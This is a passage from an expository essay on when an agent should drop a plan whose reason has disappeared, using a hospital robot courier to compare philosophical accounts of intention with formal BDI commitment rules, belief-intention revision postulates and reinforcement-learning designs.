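Having begun a trip can change what an agent should do. Suppose ward 4 would like a spare unit of blood for its refrigerator. Having it there is worth 3, and each minute of travel subtracts 1. The ward is five minutes from the blood bank, so the robot wouldn't set out for this reason alone, because the round trip would subtract 10. But suppose the robot is four minutes out when it learns of the cancellation. Turning back takes four minutes, while going on and then returning takes six. The delivery now adds only two minutes of travel,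 which subtracts less than the 3 it is worth, so the robot should make it.

The four minutes already spent matter only because they changed where the robot is. The sunk-cost error is to treat them as a reason in themselves. If the ward had no use for the spare unit, going on would take two extra minutes and achieve nothing, however far the robot had already come.

People feel a pull to finish what they have started. Allport cites experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks despite considerable opposition, and trivial tasks became "almost haunting" until people completed them. This pull may explain why someone continues a pointless trip, but that doesn't justify building it into a courier.

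A promise can give an agent a new reason to act. According to del Corral, making a promise, unlike forming an intention, means giving up the right to reconsider. If the robot courier promised the surgeons blood, they release it from that promise when they cancel the operation. If it also promised a nurse to collect samples from the ward, that promise still holds. The promise to the nurse supports the trip only if the robot wants to keep its promises or wants what keeping them achieves, but then the operation is no longer its only reason for going.

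The robot may also have coordinated its trip with other people, such as a porter waiting on ward 4 to unload the blood. It then has a reason not to keep the porter waiting, but it can usually avoid that by sending a message.

It would be stranger if the robot's own decision to go gave it a reason to go, because it could then make any pointless trip worthwhile by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, avoids it by holding that an intention can require an agent to act without being a reason to act. The agent can still repudiate the intention, and needs no reason to do so.

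### The case for sticking to a plan

Michael Bratman argues for stable intentions partly because agents have limited time to think. He also argues, as Meyer and colleagues explain, that plans help agents coordinate their own actions and work with others. A courier that reconsidered every decision in every corridor would waste time and be hard to rely on.

But saving time doesn't justify ignoring news. Suppose reviewing the plan lowers the robot's utility by 0.5, a wasted trip lowers it by 5, and there is a 1% chance that the blood is no longer needed since the last review. Even if a review would always detect this and prevent the wasted trip, it would gain only 0.05 on average, so the robot shouldn't review. But once the cancellation message lowers the probability of need to 0.01, turning back is better than carrying on by 3.95, which is much more than the 0.5 lost by reviewing.

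In Meyer and colleagues' summary, Bratman allows agents to abandon an intention when they have achieved it, when they believe it impossible, or when they abandon another intention that it serves. The list does not include learning that a reason was false. If the courier intended to supply the operation and planned to visit ward 4 as a means, it can drop both intentions, because the cancellation makes the first impossible. But if it stored only "take the blood to ward 4", none of the three conditions holds, so they don't allow it to drop the intention. Formal theories of persistent goals have the same problem.

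Bratman has also defended the rule that it is irrational to give up an intention except in favour of an alternative that one's reasons support better. Even this strict rule allows the courier to turn back, because the courier's remaining reasons favour doing so.

Broome's 2013 book *Rationality through Reasoning* has a weaker requirement. If an agent intends to do something and no "cancelling event" occurs, it must later either still intend to do it or be considering whether to do it. Del Corral lists Broome's four cancelling events: dying, coming to believe that you have already done the thing, coming to believe that it is impossible, and considering whether to do it. Discovering that your reason was false is not on the list. Taken literally, the requirement doesn't allow the courier robot's intention to disappear automatically, as Hume's longing for the fruit did. But the robot can consider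 whether to go and then drop the plan.

Del Corral objects that considering can't both meet the requirement and cancel it. Considering also doesn't settle what to do. Del Corral instead proposes that if you intend to do something at a certain time, you must try to do it then. You don't violate this if you decide beforehand not to do it. These requirements limit arbitrary or ineffective planning, but they don't require the courier to keep going once it has decided the trip is pointless.

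### Forgetting why and finding out

Stability does help an agent that has forgotten why it made a plan. Suppose the courier deletes its record of the operation to save memory but keeps the plan to visit ward 4. The plan is evidence that the courier had a good reason to go. If 98% of its planned deliveries turn out to be needed, carrying on has an expected value of 105 × 0.98 − 5 = 97.9.

Once the robot learns that the reason was false, its general record of making good plans is no longer evidence that this plan is good, because it now knows what the plan was based on and that the blood is probably not needed.

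Suppose instead that the robot has forgotten its reason before it hears that the surgeons have cancelled an operation on ward 4. It doesn't know whether this was the operation it was going to supply. If nine in ten of its trips to the ward are for operations, and the other trips are all needed, the probability that this trip is needed might fall to about 0.1. The robot should then call the ward. A robot with a record of its reason could turn back without calling.

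Del Corral doubts that rationality can forbid forgetting anything, even an intention, because forgetting isn't an action. At most, rationality can require precautions, such as setting an alarm or leaving a note. For the courier, a good precaution is to store the reason with the plan.

### Looking for another reason to continue

After the cancellation, the robot could look for other reasons to visit ward 4. It might be sensible to ask whether someone there needs the blood, since the robot is already nearby. But a search that stops as soon as it finds support for the trip is biased. Suppose the robot checks up to 20 possible reasons, all of them bad, and has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each for a good one. The chance that it mistakes at least one for a good reason is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

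The robot should instead look for the best use of the blood, wherever that is. Its final desire that patients get the blood they need supports this search. If the desire to make this particular trip has lapsed, it can't motivate the robot to look for excuses to complete the trip.

*The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* objects more broadly that the Humean model can make it rational to keep a false belief when the belief helps satisfy a desire. For example, someone who wants to improve the human condition may need an overly optimistic view of what they can achieve. But the courier's false belief that ward 4 needs blood doesn't help any patient get blood, so even a Humean courier has no reason to keep that belief.

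### Whether a false belief gives an agent a reason

Suppose a clerk typed the wrong ward number, and there was never an operation on ward 4. According to Smith's *Ethics and the A Priori*, the courier still had a motivating reason for setting out. Like Davidson, Smith takes such a reason to be a pair of mental states, and even a cat that meows at the door because it wants food has one. This doesn't mean that the cat or the courier had a good reason.

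Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, argued against the then-dominant view that your believing something motivates you. Suppose you give your cousin money for rent and then discover that your cousin wanted it for a television. It is false that your cousin needed the money for rent, but still true that you believed this. Alvarez concludes that you were motivated by what you believed, not by your believing it. You had to believe it to be motivated by it, just as you have to possess money to pay with it, but you pay with the money, not with your possession of it.

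Alvarez holds that a false belief is only an apparent reason, just as a fake Vermeer is only an apparent Vermeer. It can still motivate an agent that thinks it is true and favours the action. The preprint of the same paper, *Reasons and the Ambiguity of ‘Belief’* (2008), adds that a false belief can't justify the action.

On Alvarez's view, the robot that received the wrong ward number never had a reason for its trip, but the courier in the main example had one until the surgeons cancelled the operation. Neither robot is irrational to continue while it holds its false belief. The motive should therefore lapse when the robot gives up the belief, even if the fact that supported the trip disappeared earlier.

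If the courier robot continues after that, it may no longer have even an apparent reason. Alvarez distinguishes the reason why someone acts from their reason for acting. Arthur may shout at a traffic warden because he is angry, but his anger isn't his reason for shouting. Similarly, the robot may keep moving because nobody cleared its route instruction, but that isn't its reason for going to ward 4.

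## Formal rules for dropping goals and intentions

A programmer who agrees that the courier should turn back still has to write a rule that makes it do so. Since 1990, AI researchers have proposed many rules for dropping goals and intentions. Most are meant to stop agents from giving up too easily or continuing to pursue impossible goals. The courier has a different problem, because it can still deliver the blood but nobody needs it.

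### Three kinds of commitment

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who also described the control loop of BDI agents, defined three commitment strategies in 1991. Suppose an agent intends to bring about *p*:

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes *p* |
| Single-minded | it believes *p*, or no longer believes that *p* is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes *p*, or no longer has *p* as a goal |

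In their logic, the single-minded strategy is

INTEND(AF *p*) → A[INTEND(AF *p*) U (BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(EF *p*))]

where A means "on every possible future", E "on at least one possible future", F "at some time" and U "until".

Let *p* be "the blood is on ward 4". After the cancellation, a blindly committed courier carries on because the blood isn't there yet. A single-minded courier also carries on, because the lifts are working and it still believes it can get there. If staff sealed off the ward, only the single-minded courier would give up.

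An open-minded courier turns back if the delivery is no longer one of its goals, but the strategy doesn't determine when a goal is dropped. If the robot keeps its goals in a list and nothing deletes the ward 4 delivery, it continues like the others.

The result also depends on how the programmer words the intention. If *p* is "the operation on ward 4 has its blood", the cancellation makes *p* impossible, so even a single-minded courier turns back. However, if the courier was also going to restock the ward's refrigerator, it would drop that task too unless it had a separate intention for it.

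### A place to record the reason

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose logic of intention made an agent prefer everything it believes, offered a more flexible rule in 1990. In their definition, an agent has *p* as a persistent goal relative to a condition *q* if:

1. it believes that *p* is not true now;
2. it has the goal that *p* be true later;
3. before it gives up this goal, it must come to believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

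A programmer can use the condition *q* to record the reason for a goal. For the courier robot, *p* is "the blood is on ward 4" and *q* is "the operation needs the blood". When the robot accepts the surgeons' message, it believes that *q* is false and may drop the goal.

The definition's third clause limits when the agent may give up the goal but doesn't require it to do so. If the agent believes that *p* is already true or will never be true, the rest of the logic forces it to give up the goal, because it can prefer only worlds that it believes possible. The logic doesn't force this when the agent comes to believe that *q* is false. A world in which the surgeons have gone home and the blood arrives anyway is still possible, so the robot can go on preferring it. A programmer who wants the robot to turn back has to add a rule that it *must* drop the goal when it believes *q* is false.

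To drop the goal, the robot also has to believe that *q* is false, not merely stop believing that it is true. If the surgeons' message says only that they are reviewing the day's list, the robot has no opinion about *q* and can't drop the goal. Keeping the goal seems right while the robot waits for more news. But an agent with reason maintenance may withdraw a belief without coming to believe the opposite, and its goal would then persist indefinitely.

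If a robot courier has two reasons for its goal, *q* should be "the operation or the refrigerator needs the blood". The robot then keeps the goal until it believes that neither needs the blood. If it discovers the shortage only after setting out, someone has to rewrite *q*, or the robot may drop a goal that it now has another reason to pursue.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, complain that Cohen and Levesque don't analyse the "other reasons" for which an agent abandons a persistent goal. The logic accepts any proposition as *q*, including "it is Tuesday", and doesn't check that *q* has anything to do with why the agent wants *p*. Later BDI logics mostly treated intention as a basic notion and did not adopt Cohen and Levesque's complicated definition of it, which one textbook calls "the road to hell".

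### How often to reconsider

A rule for dropping goals has no effect until the agent applies it. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear, to test how often an agent should reconsider its plan. The agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. A "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step, a "normal" one after every four steps, and a "bold" one only after finishing its plan.

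Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. An agent could also combine the two approaches by keeping its plan until a specific event, such as its target disappearing, gave it reason to reconsider.

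A made-up calculation shows why the best interval depends on the rate of change. Suppose each review costs the courier 0.5 and each step of a pointless trip costs 1. After each review, the courier is on a trip that somebody needs, but at every step there is a fixed chance that the need disappears. The average cost per step is then:

| Steps between reviews | 1% chance per step that the need disappears | 10% chance per step |
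|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Reviewing every 50 steps is better than reviewing at every step in the slow hospital but worse in the fast one. Of the three intervals, ten steps is best in both hospitals. A courier that gets a message whenever something changes could do better still by reviewing its plan only when a message arrives.

However, frequent reviews don't help if the robot checks the wrong thing. A single-minded courier that reconsiders at every step checks whether it can still reach ward 4, finds that it can, and keeps going.

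### Working the goals out again

Another approach is to stop storing derived goals as independent items. After each change in its beliefs, the agent works out again which desires its beliefs and other desires support. Célia da Costa Pereira and Andrea Tettamanzi developed systems of this kind, using rules for conditional desires like the courier's rule about wards that need blood. In their early version, as Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, describe it, the agent does the following when its beliefs change:

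1. It removes every desire that it can't derive from a rule whose conditions it currently accepts.
2. It adds every new desire that it can derive.
3. It selects the most preferred set of desires that it can achieve together, and these become its goals.

After the cancellation, the courier no longer believes that an operation on ward 4 needs blood, so its rule no longer applies there and it drops the desire for blood on ward 4. It keeps its final desire that patients get the blood they need, which may then give it a reason to go to ward 6. If a similar rule about refrigerators also supports the trip to ward 4, the courier keeps the desire for blood there.

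This is close to motivational consistency, but a pointless desire can persist in two ways. First, when the agent adopts a desire directly, for example because someone asks it to, the system adds a rule that produces this desire under all conditions. If a dispatcher tells the courier to want blood on ward 4, no news about the operation will remove that desire. Second, two desires can support each other in a circle, as two beliefs can. To avoid this, the robot has to rebuild the whole set of desires from its unconditional ones, much as Doyle's system looks for non-circular arguments.

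da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2008), in *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs*, let beliefs and desires have strengths between 0 and 1. The strength of a belief is how far the agent trusts its source, and a rule supports its desire to the degree

strength of the rule = the smallest strength among its relevant beliefs and desires

If the courier fully trusts the report of an operation and has a desire of strength 0.7 for patients to get blood, the rule has a strength of 0.7. If trust in the report falls to 0.8, the rule's strength stays the same, because 0.7 is still the smallest number. If trust falls to 0.2, the rule's strength also falls to 0.2. In an expected-utility calculation, by contrast, any fall in the probability of need lowers the value of the trip.

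A belief is relevant only if the agent trusts it enough and no other condition in the rule is more important. In one example, a surgeon who relies only on fully trusted information is certain that a patient is in danger of death. A nurse whom the surgeon trusts to degree 0.8 reports that the patient is allergic to anaesthesia. The danger and the allergy are equally important, but only the belief about the danger meets the surgeon's threshold of full trust, so the surgeon decides on that basis alone.

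A courier could ignore a cancellation in the same way. Suppose its rule has two equally important conditions, "the operation is booked" and "the operation is not cancelled", and it also relies only on fully trusted information. It is certain of the booking and trusts the cancellation message to degree 0.8, so "not cancelled" has a strength of 0.2. This is below the threshold, so the condition is left out of the calculation and the booking alone supports the trip. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi want the threshold to keep unreliable information from driving decisions, but here it excludes evidence against the trip.

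Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri's "The role of beliefs in goal dynamics" (2007) distinguishes beliefs by how they support a goal. Some beliefs activate the goal. Others concern whether it is already achieved or impossible, what resources it would take, whether it conflicts with other goals, and whether the agent has the means and the right conditions to act. A goal has to pass through stages that depend on these beliefs before it becomes an intention, and it can lose its support at any stage.

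On this account, "an operation needs blood" is an activating belief, while "the east lift is working" is a belief about the means. If the lift breaks, the robot still has its goal and should look for another route. If the surgeons cancel the operation, the robot no longer has a reason for the goal, and looking for another route would be a mistake. Rules that drop a goal only when it is achieved or impossible can't make this distinction, because they don't include the beliefs that activated the goal.

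### Requests and priorities

Some agents get their goals from other people and have no record of why those people want them. Steven Shapiro, Yves Lespérance and Levesque modelled such agents in the situation calculus, a logical language that describes the world as a tree of situations connected by actions. An agent adopts a requested goal unless it conflicts with one the agent already has. It then keeps the goal until someone cancels the request, even if it comes to believe that the goal is impossible.

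Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, changed the last part. Their agent keeps a list of requests in order of priority. In each situation, it goes down the list and chooses every request that it believes it can fulfil together with the ones already chosen. A request it believes is impossible produces no goal but stays on the list. If the agent later finds that it was wrong, it may adopt the goal again.

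Whether the courier robot continues its delivery depends on which message the surgeons send. If they say "We have cancelled the operation", the robot carries on because the delivery is still possible. It turns back if they say "We no longer want the blood", because that cancels the request. Suppose they send only the first message and the lifts then break down. The robot drops the goal because it believes delivery is impossible. When it learns that a lift was working after all, it sets off again with the blood, even though it knows the operation has been cancelled.

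The rule can also drop goals that the agent should keep. As Shapiro and Brewka write it, the agent deletes a requested goal when *anyone* cancels a request for it. If a nurse and the surgeons have both asked for blood on ward 4, the surgeons' cancellation removes the nurse's request as well. To avoid this, the robot would need to record who asked for what, just as it needs to record which beliefs support which desires.

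Khan and Lespérance also recompute an agent's chosen goals after each event, but from a ranked list of the agent's own goals. In their example, an agent wants, in order of priority, always to be rich, eventually to get a PhD, and always to be happy. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with always being rich or always being happy, so she pursues wealth and happiness. When she goes bankrupt, she can no longer always be rich, so she pursues the PhD and stops pursuing happiness, which ranks below it. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that these goals are less stable than Bratman's intentions, since she gives up happiness although it is still possible.

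If "the blood is on ward 4" is on the courier's list as a separate goal, the cancellation doesn't make it impossible, so the robot keeps pursuing it. Khan and Lespérance suggest tying a subgoal to its parent by having the agent store the two as a single goal. The courier's entry would be "the blood is on ward 4 *and* the operation has its blood". Once the robot knows there will be no operation, the whole entry is impossible, and the robot stops pursuing it. A courier with two reasons for the trip could have another entry for ward 4 and the refrigerator, which would still support going.

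This gives the right result for both couriers without a separate record of reasons. However, Khan and Lespérance's agent has knowledge instead of belief, so everything it takes to be true is true. Their framework can represent surgeons cancelling an operation, but not an agent that was wrong about the operation because a clerk typed the wrong ward number.

### Plans as assumptions

In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed treating an agent's beliefs and intentions as a database that a separate planner uses. The planner decides what to do, while the database keeps the beliefs and intentions consistent with each other. Once an intention is in the database, the planner can assume that the agent will carry it out, and can base further plans on it. If the courier intends to be on ward 4 at 9:10, for instance, the planner can schedule a sample collection there at 9:15. Shoham later developed his ideas in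 the calendar application Timeful.

An agent that reasons this way has to distinguish beliefs that depend on its plans from those that don't. Drew McDermott illustrated the danger in 1982 with a story about Dudley, who plans to rescue Nell from a railway track. Dudley expects the plan to succeed, so he stops believing that the train will hit her. That belief was his reason for the plan, so he drops the plan, and then he believes again that the train will hit her. The courier could make the same mistake by dropping its delivery because it expects that delivery to give ward 4 enough blood. A rule that drops an action when its reason disappears must therefore ignore changes in belief that depend on the action itself.

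Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham gave the first formal account of the database in 2010. Van Zee and colleagues, including Icard and Pacuit, developed it further. In their version, an intention is an action paired with a time, such as (*deliver*, 9:10). A "strong" belief concerns what is true or possible whatever the agent does. A "weak" belief follows from the strong beliefs plus the assumption that the agent will do what it intends. Dudley would still have the strong belief that the train will hit Nell unless someone moves her, so expecting to succeed would not remove his reason to act.

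Intentions and strong beliefs are *coherent* when the agent doesn't rule out carrying out all the intended actions. Suppose the robot intends to deliver at time 1 and charge at time 3. The coherence formula is

Cohere(*I*) = ◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(*deliver*, *x*, *charge*)₁

The formula means that, at time 0, it is possible for the preconditions to hold for delivering, doing some action *x*, and then charging, starting at time 1. The database is coherent if the strong beliefs are consistent with this formula. The robot doesn't have to believe that the preconditions will hold, so it can plan to use a lift without first checking that the lift works.

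The formula refers to a whole sequence of actions because checking each action's precondition separately is not enough. Van Zee and colleagues give the example of Bobby, a household robot that has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not both. Icard, Pacuit and Shoham's condition required only a possible future in which the precondition of each intended action holds. Both preconditions hold in a future where Bobby buys neither and keeps the money, so the condition wrongly allows Bobby to intend both purchases.

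A plan can be coherent without being sensible. If Bobby could afford both purchases by robbing a bank in between, the two intentions would be coherent, and Bobby might weakly believe that it will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues suggest adding a strong belief that Bobby won't do this, or removing robbery from its available actions.

### Revising intentions after beliefs

Van Zee and colleagues define what happens when an agent learns something and may also adopt a new intention. It first revises its strong beliefs using Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of the AGM postulates. Intentions play no part in this step, which prevents wishful thinking. The agent then revises its intentions to fit the new beliefs. If *I* is the old set of intentions, *i* the new intention and *I*′ the result, the postulates are:

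| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | *I*′ is coherent with the revised beliefs |
| P2 | If *i* is coherent on its own, *I*′ contains it |
| P3 | If *i* is coherent with all the old intentions, *I*′ contains all of them |
| P4 | *I*′ contains nothing except old intentions and *i* |
| P5 | Adding back any intentions that the agent dropped would make *I*′ incoherent |

Their representation theorem describes every method of revision that satisfies these postulates and the ones for beliefs. Let *ψ* be the old beliefs, *φ* the new information and *ψ*′ the revised beliefs. A method satisfies the postulates exactly when there is a plausibility ranking ≤ of the possible models for each *ψ*, and a selection function γ for each *I*, such that

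models of *ψ*′ = the most plausible models of *φ*, according to the ranking for *ψ*

*I*′ = γ(models of *ψ*′, *i*), using the selection function for *I*

The selection function has to satisfy the same five conditions as the postulates. The theorem is useful because an engineer who supplies a suitable ranking and selection function gets a method that meets all the postulates. But the old beliefs *ψ* affect the intentions only through the revised beliefs *ψ*′, so the selection function doesn't receive any record of which belief the agent gave up or which intention had depended on it.

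The courier robot intends only to deliver the blood, learns that the surgeons have cancelled the operation, and adopts no new intention. The corridors and lifts are still usable, so the delivery is coherent with the robot's revised beliefs. P3 therefore requires the robot to keep the intention, and P4 prevents it from adding another. The robot would violate the postulates by turning back, whereas Cohen and Levesque's definition merely permits the pointless delivery.

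Van Zee and colleagues say they deliberately left out the purposes for which agents form intentions, although they consider goals central to revision. They add that an agent with information about its goals could replace an intention instead of just discarding it. For example, the courier could take the blood to ward 6.

In an informal example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to cook dinner on the assumption that some friends are coming, and they say that Bobby should drop the intention on learning that the friends aren't. This depends on Bobby's purpose in cooking, since Bobby can cook whether or not anyone comes. To get the result they want, a programmer has to make the friends' attendance a precondition of cooking.

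The courier's programmer could likewise make "the operation needs the blood" a precondition of delivering. The logic treats preconditions as sufficient for an action to be possible, not as necessary, so this wouldn't imply that delivery is physically impossible when nobody needs the blood. The robot would then drop its intention once it ruled out any need. But the programmer would have to foresee every good reason for a delivery and include it in the precondition, as with Cohen and Levesque's *q*.

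Without such a precondition, a pointless intention can even displace a useful one. To show that an agent can satisfy their postulates through repeated revisions, van Zee and colleagues give a method that accepts the new intention if possible, then goes through the old ones from earliest to latest and keeps each one that still fits. Suppose the courier intends to deliver to ward 4 at 9:10 and to ward 6 at 9:30. It then learns that the operation on ward 4 is off and that its battery will last for only one delivery. Because the method checks the ward 4 delivery first, the courier keeps that pointless delivery and drops the useful one to ward 6.

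John Grant, Sarit Kraus, Donald Perlis and Michael Wooldridge's "Postulates for revising BDI structures" (2010) gives purposes a larger role. Its postulates cover adding and removing beliefs, desires and intentions, as well as changing the value of a desire or the cost of an action. A delivery that achieves nothing the agent values has only a cost, so the agent has a reason to drop it even if it is feasible. This still depends on which desires the programmer lists. If the list includes "blood is on ward 4" with a fixed value, the delivery still achieves something the agent values after the cancellation. To avoid this, the programmer has to list the desire that patients get the blood they need instead.

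### The dentist, the meal and the film

An agent may get a different result if it handles new beliefs and intentions one at a time rather than together. In van Zee and colleagues' example, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out for a meal. It learns that it can't eat after seeing the dentist, and also forms an intention to see a film at the time of the meal.

If the agent handles both changes together, it must include the film if possible. The film rules out the meal, because the agent can do only one thing at a time, but it doesn't rule out the dentist. By P5, the agent keeps the dentist:

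{dentist, meal} → {dentist, film}

Now suppose that the agent revises its intentions after learning about the dentist, before it considers the film. It has to give up either the dentist or the meal, and the postulates allow it to keep either one. If it keeps the meal, it then has to give that up for the film:

{dentist, meal} → {meal} → {film}

The agent ends up without its dental appointment, although it could have gone to the dentist and then the film. If it had kept the appointment in the first step, it would have reached the same result as the joint revision.

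The courier could lose a useful trip in the same way. Suppose it intends to take blood to ward 6 and then collect samples from ward 2, but learns that it can't do both. At the same moment, someone asks it to move a bed during the time it had set aside for the samples. If it gives up the blood delivery to keep the samples, and only then reads the request about the bed, it loses the samples too. It should read all its waiting messages before it drops any task.

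### When actions may fail

*Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to actions with uncertain results. The agent's beliefs describe a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the current state. The agent's intentions can be complex statements about what will happen over time, not just actions planned for specific times.

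A set of beliefs and an intention Φ are *θ-coherent* if there is a model of the beliefs, and a policy in that model, for which

P(Φ comes true) > θ

The designer chooses the threshold θ. In Motamed and colleagues' example, Theo has $5 and intends to go to a concert. If he goes to the ticket office, he has at least a 90% chance of getting in, but he has to spend his $5. If he stays at home, he has at most a 1% chance of getting a free ticket in the post. He then forms an intention to buy a $5 drink. He can do both only if he gets the free ticket, so the two intentions are coherent for θ = 0 but not for θ = 0.05. With the higher threshold, he has to give up the concert to keep the intention to buy the drink.

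Theo may also drop an intention because of news. If the band becomes famous and his chance of buying a ticket falls to 1%, going to the concert is no longer 0.05-coherent. This rule models many real decisions better than one that keeps an intention as long as success is possible at all.

The postulates for intentions are close to those for beliefs. The result must include the new intention and must be θ-coherent if the new intention is. The agent must also keep its old intention if the old and new intentions are θ-coherent together. The agent compares intentions by the weak beliefs they lead to, so two differently worded intentions can count as the same. Since the courier forms no new intention when it gets the surgeons' message, it must keep its old intention as long as that intention is θ-coherent.

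If the courier's intention is "the blood reaches ward 4", its chance of success might be 0.99 after the cancellation. The rule ignores the 0.01 probability that the operation needs the blood, so the robot must carry on for any threshold below 0.99. Adding probabilities changes when an action counts as feasible, but the rule still doesn't require the action to have a purpose.

Because intentions can be complex, the programmer could instead write "the blood reaches ward 4 *and* the operation there needs it". If the robot believes that the probability that the operation needs the blood is at most 0.01, this intention is not 0.05-coherent, so the robot has to give it up. But if its beliefs don't settle whether the need is likely, the need is likely in some model of those beliefs, and the robot keeps the intention.

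A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to the stakes. With the earlier utilities, the courier should carry on if the probability of need is above 1/21, or about 0.048, which happens to be close to a threshold of 0.05. If a needed delivery were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability would be about 0.005. The courier should then carry on at a probability of 0.01, since the expected utility is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 5 = 5.05, but under the 0.05 threshold it would still give up the intention.

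Adding the purpose to the intention also has a less obvious problem. Motamed and colleagues describe a method for computing revisions in which the agent has a list of successively weaker versions of each intention. It goes down the list until it finds one that is θ-coherent with its beliefs and any new intention. The courier's list might begin:

1. The blood reaches ward 4 and the operation there needs it.
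2. The blood reaches ward 4.

After the cancellation, the robot rejects the first version and adopts the second, so it still intends to make the trip even though it has given up the purpose. The postulates allow this list because "the blood reaches ward 4" is a weaker version of the original intention. They also allow a list that goes straight from the first version to no intention, but the programmer has to know to write it that way. Khan and Lespérance's combined goals avoid this problem because their agent pursues each entry as a whole or not at all.

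### What each rule makes the courier do

Throughout the table, the robot has accepted the cancellation, can still reach ward 4 and has formed no new intention. Its stored intention or goal is "the blood is on ward 4" unless another is listed. In the last column, it also believes that the ward's refrigerator needs the blood and that restocking it is worth the trip.

| Rule | The operation was the only reason | The refrigerator also needs blood |
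|---|---|---|
| Blind commitment | Carries on | Carries on |
| Single-minded commitment | Carries on | Carries on |
| Open-minded commitment | Turns back only if another rule removes the goal | Carries on unless another rule removes the goal |
| Persistent goal relative to the operation's need | May turn back | May turn back, although it has a good reason to go |
| Persistent goal relative to either need | May turn back | Carries on |
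| Desires worked out again from conditional rules, without thresholds for trust | Turns back | Carries on |
| Shapiro and Brewka's requested goals | Carries on until someone cancels the request | Carries on until someone cancels the request |
| Khan and Lespérance's ranked goals, each stored with its parent goal | Turns back | Carries on |
| Grant and colleagues' values and costs, with a desire for patients to get the blood they need | Turns back | Carries on |
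| Van Zee and colleagues' coherence, with only physical preconditions | Must carry on | Must carry on |
| Motamed and colleagues' θ-coherence, θ = 0.05 | Must carry on | Must carry on |
| The same, with the operation's need written into the intention | Gives up the original intention, but may keep the trip | Gives up the original intention, but may keep the trip |

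## Learned behaviour that outlasts its reason

Rules for dropping goals work only on an agent that stores its goals and beliefs as entries a program can look up. A courier that learns by trial and error may have no such entries. It tries actions, receives a reward for each result, and repeats the actions that earned high rewards. If trips to ward 4 earned high rewards because operations there needed blood, the courier can develop a strong tendency to go there without recording anything about operations, which leaves no belief for the surgeons' message to correct.

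### A stored value and 22 useless trips

Suppose ward 4 has an operation every morning. Delivering blood for it is worth 10, less 1 for the trip. The surgeons then move all their operations to another hospital, so a delivery to ward 4 is worth 0.

A robot that plans with a model of the hospital (a *model-based* agent) predicts the result of each trip before it sets off. Once the surgeons' message changes its model, it values the delivery at 0 and stays where it is.

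A *model-free* robot stores only the value of each action. After every trip, it moves that value part of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The 0.1 is the learning rate. The robot goes whenever the stored value is higher than the cost of the trip. Each useless delivery takes a tenth off the value, from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, and so on. After 21 useless trips the value is 1.09, so the robot goes again. After the 22nd it is 0.98, and the robot stops. If the delivery had been worth 100, the robot would have made 44 useless trips. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the original 22 trips to 4, but the stored value would then swing widely whenever rewards varied from day to day.

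The stored 10 also mixes belief with desire. It could have come from deliveries worth 10 every morning, or from deliveries worth 20 that somebody needed on half the mornings. The robot doesn't record which, so there is no separate probability for an engineer to correct.

A model-free robot can still respond to news at once if its training included similar news. If it has often received cancellation messages and received no reward for going anyway, it will have learned a separate, low value for going after a cancellation. It would then behave just like the planner until the news came in an unfamiliar form, such as a porter mentioning that the operating theatre had flooded.

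### Storing where an action leads

The *successor representation* lies between these two designs. For each state *s*, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state *s*′ later on, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition:

M(*s*, *s*′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × (1 if the agent is in *s*′ at time *t*, otherwise 0) ], starting from *s*

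To value a state, the agent multiplies these expected visits by the reward for each state and adds up the results:

V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s*′) × r(*s*′)

The rewards are stored in a separate list, so if one changes, every value that depends on it changes at the next calculation, as *Reward Bases* points out. But M summarises whole journeys, and the agent normally learns it by making them. If one link in a journey changes, its expected visits for earlier states stay the same until the agent travels from those states again.

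The effect of the cancellation therefore depends on what the engineer listed as rewarding. Suppose the list gives 10 to "blood is on ward 4". Someone can change that entry to 0 when the operations end, and the robot stops at once. Now suppose the list gives 10 to "a patient receives needed blood", which is closer to the robot's final desire. That entry shouldn't change, because such deliveries are as valuable as ever. What has changed is that going to ward 4 no longer leads to one. The robot's expectation that it does starts at 1 and falls by a tenth with each useless trip, so this robot also makes 22 of them:

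| Design | An engineer sets the value of a needed delivery to 0 | The surgeons end the operations |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a model | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| Stores expected future states | Stops at once | Stops after 22 useless trips |
| Stores action values | Stops after 22 useless trips | Stops after 22 useless trips |

So an engineer can change what the successor robot wants without changing its predictions, but she can't easily update one fact about the hospital, because the stored predictions combine many facts. The predictions also depend on what the robot used to want. If it has visited ward 9 on only one in a hundred trips to the west wing, it predicts about 0.01 visits to ward 9 per trip. When a delivery there becomes worth 100, that adds only 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the value the robot assigns to the wing's entrance, although the robot could go to ward 9 every time.

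### Tests on animals and people

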